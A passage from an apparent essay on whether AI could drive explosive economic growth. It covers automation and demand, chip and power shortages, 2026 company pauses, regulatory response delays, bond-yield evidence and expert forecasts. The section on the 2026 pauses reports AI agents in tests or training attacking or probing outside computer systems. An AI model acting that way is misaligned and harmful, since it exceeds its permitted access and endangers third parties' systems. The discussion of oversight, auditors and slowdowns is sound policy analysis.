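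Falling wages would somewhat weaken firms' incentive to automate. If the wage in the example fell to $60, automating a task would save $30 instead of $70. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, firms would instead automate too little, because the workers' extra spending would benefit every firm, not only the one that automated.

The model covers one industry over one period. In its basic version, output is fixed, so weak demand lowers prices and profits but not production. Some companies already attribute large layoffs to AI, such as Block, a payments company that cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Mass layoffs together with falling profits would support the model, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement has not yet been large or fast enough to produce this pattern.

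### Whether owners can replace workers' spending

The money that workers lose becomes extra profit for the owners of the machines, who could spend or invest it. Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, cites Say's law, the principle that supply creates its own demand because producers can exchange what they make for other goods.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that owners' spending narrows the gap but does not close it. If owners in the example spent half of their profits on the industry's products, firms would automate 61% of tasks instead of 65%. However, this counts only spending within one industry. They argue that adding more industries would make the problem worse, because layoffs in each would hurt sales in all the others. But owners' spending and investment would also reach those other industries, so adding them could make the problem either better or worse overall.

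In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas works out what it would take for demand to collapse. In one scenario, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 5%, and cheaper goods raise basic consumption only slightly. Output then falls by 48%, even though the economy could produce far more. This scenario leaves out investment. With investment included, output would stay level only if investment rose from 15% to more than half of output.

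Imas thinks output is unlikely to fall, because labour's share would probably fall not as far and more slowly, rich people would find new things to want, and governments would step in, perhaps by giving everyone a stake in a public investment fund. Weak demand could still slow growth.

Government policy could also decide the outcome. In Fornaro and Wolf's model (*Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, 2026), automation causes a slump if policy does not react, but an investment-led boom if the central bank keeps everyone employed. The boom is hard to manage because automation raises inflation at first, and weak spending by workers may later require interest rates below zero. Fornaro and Wolf suggest employment subsidies, which lower firms' costs while supporting workers' incomes.

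Weak demand would therefore stop explosive growth only if owners saw too little profit in building more machines. The models that produce such growth assume instead that a large share of output goes into new capital.

### Memory chips and electricity

Supply rather than demand limited investment in AI in 2026. The clearest shortage was in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked chips that feed data to AI processors. SK Hynix, one of the main producers, estimated that demand for HBM was about twice the supply, according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026). Samsung had already allocated its entire 2027 output of HBM4, the latest generation. It expected the shortage to worsen that year and continue in 2028, partly because newer generations need larger chips with more layers.

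SK Hynix expects demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030. TechRadar's *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix* (2026) quotes the company, which attributes this partly to the "long lead time required to build new production facilities". Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026) reports that one $13 billion plant will start operating only in 2030. A quantity that doubled every four months would double at least nine times before then, growing more than 500-fold.

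Memory makers benefit from talk of a shortage, so their forecasts deserve some caution. Contracts are better evidence, because customers have committed to them. According to Clubic's *Mauvaise nouvelle : la crise de la RAM va durer beaucoup*, 14 large customers have signed for more than half of SK Hynix's capacity in 2027 and 2028.

A shortage slows growth at first and can speed it up later. SK Hynix's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than four times that of a year earlier, and almost 80% of it was operating profit. Such profits encourage companies to build plants, but the new supply arrives years later, so a model should make chip supply depend on past investment. Supply could overshoot if demand changes in the meantime, a risk Howell (2026) also raises in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*.

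The memory shortage limits growth that needs more hardware. Whether it also stops AI from improving software on existing chips depends on how well research labour can replace computing power. The shortage could also protect some jobs for a while. In an extension of Korinek and Suh's model, wages fall as more chips arrive and recover only after machines have taken over all the newly automatable tasks.

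Evidence that electricity is limiting growth is weaker. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust*, an opinion article, argues that data centres could raise energy costs and inflation and are already provoking local opposition. It also says that faster progress in AI requires faster modernisation of power grids, but that investment rates in Britain and the United States are flat or falling. These are reasons to expect a limit, but they do not show how long new data centres wait for a grid connection.

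A hypothetical example shows how soon electricity could limit AI's growth. Suppose AI uses 1% of the world's electricity and its computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, as the supply of AI chips recently has. If computing per unit of electricity rises 40% a year, AI would need all of the world's present electricity supply in a little over five years. Hardware growth would have to slow well before then, unless efficiency improved much faster.

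### The pauses of 2026

Companies can also slow AI deliberately. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in 2026, after AI agents in tests or training had attacked or probed outside computer systems. On 18 August, about five weeks after a July attack, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that it halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

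By 25 September, OpenAI had announced a broader pause covering training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Press Trust of India traced the pause to an incident five days earlier, while the Associated Press linked it to incidents during the summer. OpenAI therefore took between five days and a few months to react, depending on what prompted the pause.

These pauses show that a company can stop some of its own work quickly, but not that doing so slows progress much. METR's report, for example, found no return to Anthropic's earlier, slower pace.

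On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a wider slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace progress. Both companies committed to accepting the evaluators, a step that a company can take alone more easily than it can slow down while its rivals continue.

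The American government refused to slow AI. On 29 September, within weeks of Amodei's essay, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. The same day, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which has no legal force. One reason for the refusal, the Korea Times suggests, is that both parties in Washington see AI as a race that only one country can win.

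### How much growth happens before a brake acts

If capability grows exponentially and doubles every T, it grows by a factor of 2^(D/T) in the time D that a response takes to begin working.

| Doubling time | Growth in five days | Growth in six months | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 3% | 2.8-fold | 64-fold |
| One month | 12% | 64-fold | 17 million-fold |

Suppose regulators measure capability by time horizon and decide to act when it reaches 16 hours, but their rules take six months to come into effect. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it would by then be about 45 hours, just over a working week. If it doubles every month, it would be 1,024 hours, about half a working year. To keep capability below a chosen limit, regulators would have to begin the process at about 35% of that limit in the slower case and at less than 2% in the faster one.

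In a growth equation, the brake depends on how high A was some time ago:

dA/dt = kA^p − B(A(t − D))

The brake B is zero until A passes the level that triggers a response, and then it subtracts from growth. Earlier, a delay in the feedback driving growth kept A finite. A delay D in the brake has the opposite effect, because growth continues unchecked until D has passed.

Whether a six-month response is fast enough also depends on the growth exponent p. If A's current growth rate would double it every four months and p is 1.1, A grows about 3-fold in six months, close to the exponential result. If p is 2 at the same initial rate, the singular time is 5.8 months away, so a six-month response would come too late. Something else, such as a minimum generation time, would have to limit growth first.

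Noahpinion argues that slowing progress could delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it. Halving the rate of progress might move its start from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Preventing it would require a complete halt. Vinge thought this impossible in 1993 because any country or company that held back would expect others to go ahead. According to Noahpinion, people might accept a slowdown if they become frightened enough, but a halt is not possible.

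A slowdown can add calendar time and limit how much capability grows during a response. If capability doubles every four months, halving the pace reduces growth over a six-month response from 2.8-fold to 1.7-fold. If capability doubles every month, halving the pace reduces that growth from 64-fold to 8-fold. A slowdown late in the acceleration would therefore add less time but prevent far more growth during the response. It would need rules and enforcement prepared in advance to be in force by then. If that preparation also cut the response time from six months to one, capability doubling every two months would grow by only about 41% before the next measure took effect.

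## What market prices and forecasters imply

Rules for slowing AI take time to prepare, so governments would benefit from knowing early whether explosive growth is coming. Long-term lenders have a financial reason to think about it, and economists and AI researchers have answered surveys on it. The interest rates lenders accept and the survey answers are both indirect evidence, because they reflect expectations rather than what AI is doing.

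### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

The real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes the rate up. An expected catastrophe should also push it up, since nobody wants savings they won't live to spend. Economists summarise the argument in a formula:

r = ρ + δ + γg

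Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that makes repayment worthless, and g is expected growth in consumption per person. γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. At γ = 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. A fuller version subtracts a term for uncertainty, because people who are unsure of their future income save more.

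Suppose ρ is 1% and γ is 1. With 2% growth and no risk of catastrophe, the real rate is 3%. If everyone expected 30% growth instead, the rate would be 31%. With 2% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, it would be 4%.

Investors who think explosive growth is possible but unlikely would move the rate much less. The table applies the same values to the yield (yearly return) on a 30-year bond.

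| Chance that investors give the event | Yield if the event is 30% growth from year 15 | Yield if the event is extinction within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| 100% | 16% | Nobody would lend |

After 15 years of 30% growth, people would be so rich that the repayment would mean little to them. A 10% chance of this therefore lowers the price of a 30-year bond by about 10%, which raises its annual yield by less than 0.4 percentage points. Even infinite output could not have a larger effect than an equal chance of extinction, because a repayment cannot be worth less than nothing.

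### Low yields and their possible meanings

In 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this argument to real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans. They pointed out that these rates were low, although both a growth explosion and a catastrophe should make them high. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

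The test needs evidence that expected growth raises interest rates. Earlier studies, mostly of short-term rates, had found a weak or even negative relationship. Chow and his co-authors later compared countries and found that medium-term real rates were higher where people expected faster growth and where growth turned out to be faster. But growth rates ordinarily differ between countries by a few percentage points, so the comparison provides little evidence about growth of 30%.

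Thirty-year inflation-protected US Treasury bonds yielded about 2.5% for most of 2025, compared with more than 4% in early 2000. If the yield would have been 2% had investors not considered AI, the extra half point corresponds to about a 14% chance of a singularity or extinction within 30 years. The chance is about 25% if the yield without AI would have been 1.5%, and zero if it would have been 2.5%. Nobody knows that yield precisely enough to choose between these estimates. Yields at this level are hard to reconcile with a general belief among investors that explosive growth is near, but they could reflect a modest chance of it.

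Other forces can easily outweigh the effect of AI on yields. The same yield rose from about −0.4% at the end of 2021 to 2.5%, while central banks were raising interest rates to fight inflation and governments were borrowing heavily. Those are much more likely explanations than AI. If AI explained the whole rise, investors would have added 58 percentage points to their estimate of the chance of a singularity or extinction.

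Prices might also fail to reflect the views of the few investors who expect explosive growth. An investor who expects it in 2040 can bet on higher yields by selling long-term bonds, but profits only when other investors come to agree. That could take many years, and a bet on extinction would never pay off. These investors may have too little money or patience to move a market as large as the one for US government debt.

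The formula also assumes that growth means consuming more of the same things. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth can take different forms. For example, someone who expected AI to produce new treatments for the diseases of old age might save more to afford them.

### Yields fall when new models come out

If investors connected AI with growth, bond yields should move when investors learn something about AI. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tested this in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, using 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. The July 2026 version of the paper reports that long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and were still lower six weeks later.

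Repeating the analysis with 5,000 random sets of dates tested whether the movements could be coincidence. Within 15 trading days of a release, movements this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time, after allowing for the number of bonds tested. Within 30 trading days, the figure was 13%, too high to rule out coincidence.

The pattern was clearer once they separated good news about AI progress from bad. They sorted releases by whether the expected date of general AI moved earlier or later on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases that moved the date earlier and did not change significantly around the other 13. The estimated effect for the 17 was still a fall when they left out any one, two or three releases, though it sometimes lost statistical significance.

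This is the opposite of what the simple formula predicts for good news about growth. With γ at 2, an average release would have lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. If those changes lasted, 30 releases would have lowered expected growth by 1.5 points. It is hard to believe that improvements in AI made investors that much more pessimistic.

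Andrews and Farboodi discuss explanations in which yields can fall while expected growth rises:

- AI may enrich people who own shares while the people whose saving sets bond prices expect to consume less.
- Wealthy owners may save much of what they gain, which raises demand for safe bonds.
- Faster growth may improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer.

In Caleb Maresca's model, AI's gains are unequal. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. Yet Maresca's earlier *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) found that expecting transformative AI could push interest rates up before any breakthrough. Whether AI raises or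 lowers interest rates therefore depends on who gains from it and who buys bonds.

Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) extended the test to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields rose around their releases. This could be because open models spread the gains more widely, but the open and closed models also came from different companies and were released on different dates.

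The movements are good evidence that bond investors respond to AI news. But they weaken the argument from low yields, because yields might also be low if investors expected rapid, unequal growth.

### Fast AI, moderate growth

Surveys ask people directly, which avoids having to interpret prices. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. They collected the answers between October 2025 and February 2026 and published the results in March.

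Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, outperforms every freelance software engineer and can write a prize-winning book. Its robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people. The instructions distinguished AI's abilities from its adoption, which regulation or social norms might delay.

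Respondents then forecast average yearly growth in US GDP for two five-year periods. The table gives the median answers.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

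The forecasts for 2045–2049 are more informative, because much of 2025–2029 would pass before AI had all the abilities in the scenario. The median economist expects growth of only 3.5% in the later period, fifteen years or more after AI surpasses people at most tasks in the scenario. That is lower than the American average of about 4% from 1951 to 1973.

Economists most often explained their forecasts by slow adoption, noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. In the scenario, AI surpasses people at most tasks but not all, so the remaining tasks could still limit growth.

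Median forecasts don't show how likely the more extreme outcomes are. The typical economist gives a 10% chance of growth above 7% in the late 2040s if the rapid scenario happens, and economists on average give that scenario a 14% chance. Multiplying the two gives about a 1.4% chance of growth above 7% by that route, although AI that progressed more slowly before 2030 could also produce such growth later. Karger and colleagues cut off forecasts at 10% growth when they combined them into one distribution, so their charts cannot show how likely anyone thinks 30% growth is.

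The small sample is another limit. Of the 4,866 experts invited, only 121, or about 2.5%, gave usable answers. They were paid $100 an hour for a survey that took eight hours on average. The economists' answers were weighted by experience and region, but the experts who accepted may still have unusual views. The survey also ended months before METR reported that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed.

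### When AI arrives and how fast output grows

Forecasting when AI will reach some ability is different from forecasting economic growth. A survey by Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement among experts about the long-run economy came from different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, rather than how fast AI would improve. Cunningham had argued the reverse in 2025. If the survey is right, people who agree on when AI will reach each ability could still disagree widely about growth.

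How much AI will speed up research is an intermediate question. The answers below come from different groups and use different definitions, so they do not form one consistent forecast.

| Question | Respondents | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI outperform people at every task? | 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | Median of 2047 |
| Will AI make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years? | AI researchers, 2023 | 53% gave it at least even odds |
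| How fast will US output grow in 2045–2049 if AI progress is rapid? | AI experts, 2025–2026 | Median of 5.3% a year |

The 53% figure comes from an AI Impacts survey reported by the Future of Life Institute. The survey question assumed that AI would automate most research and development. Someone could expect technological progress to speed up that much and still expect only 5% growth, but they would need to explain what keeps the new technology out of the economy for so long.

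Wording can also change a forecast by decades. In the 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for machines doing every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that reached the first milestone should be able to reach the second soon afterwards. The 69-year gap suggests that many researchers had not reconciled their answers, or were thinking about adoption in one case and ability in the other.

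### The public warnings of 2026

In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a four-sentence statement called "We Must Act Now". Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories included 16 Nobel laureates and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. The statement, quoted in Newsday, says that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". It adds that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time, and that large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards are both possible.

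The statement gives no probability and no growth rate. Another acceleration as large as the one around the Industrial Revolution would raise growth to about 30% a year, but work and incomes could also change greatly without growth that fast. An economist could sign the statement because of a 5% risk and still have a median forecast of 2.5% growth. The signatures therefore show that many prominent economists take the possibility seriously, but they don't show that those economists expect it.

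A paper of 28 September argues that automating AI research might compress years of AI progress into months or less. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. According to GovAI's summary, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and automation could add the equivalent of millions. The paper also argues that preliminary evidence suggests the feedback from AI improving AI could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate.

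The idea production function gives a rough check. Going from thousands of researchers to millions, a thousandfold increase, would make research about 32 times as fast at first if λ is 0.5, but only about four times as fast if λ is 0.2. Fitting a year of progress into a month requires a 12-fold speed-up, so λ would have to be at least 0.36, even with enough chips for every experiment. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, the paper includes the caveat that limits on hardware, incomplete automation or diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion.

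The paper recommends that governments place auditors inside AI companies and require reports on the pace of progress and the extent of automation. It also proposes preparing a speed limit on AI capabilities, ways to shut down dangerous experiments, and international agreements to slow down if necessary. The paper argues for preparing under uncertainty, so its proposals do not depend on an explosion being likely. It does not forecast GDP.

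The warnings are not independent of each other or of the growth models. Korinek helped organise the July statement, co-wrote the September paper and led Anthropic's economic scenarios. Pachocki and Clark know more than outsiders about research inside their companies, but they also have a stake in how people see that research.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Recent panels have expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median date for AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035 among superforecasters and 2030 among experts. AI systems reached it in July 2025. AI researchers' median date for AI outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier in a single year, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

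Forecasts have also predicted change too early. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected machines to be able to do any human work within 20 years. Von Foerster's date for an infinite population was wrong because he extrapolated an acceleration that was about to end, and the AI Futures Model led its developers to push back their own forecast for the automation of coding. A panel that underestimated the pace of progress in mathematics could therefore still overestimate it in robotics or research.

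Reporting errors can add to forecasting errors. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its first report on a three-year panel of AI experts because it had misdescribed answers to a question about how experts would later judge AI progress. Predicting experts' judgement is different from giving the probability of an outcome, since someone could be certain that a quarter of experts will choose the rapid scenario without thinking it has a 25% chance of coming true.

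This record doesn't test the most important forecast for explosive growth, how fast output grows once AI can do most work, because no economy has been in that position. The survey's overall forecast for 2025–2029 can be checked in 2030, but growth near 2.5% would be little evidence about the rapid scenario unless AI had by then reached the abilities described in it.
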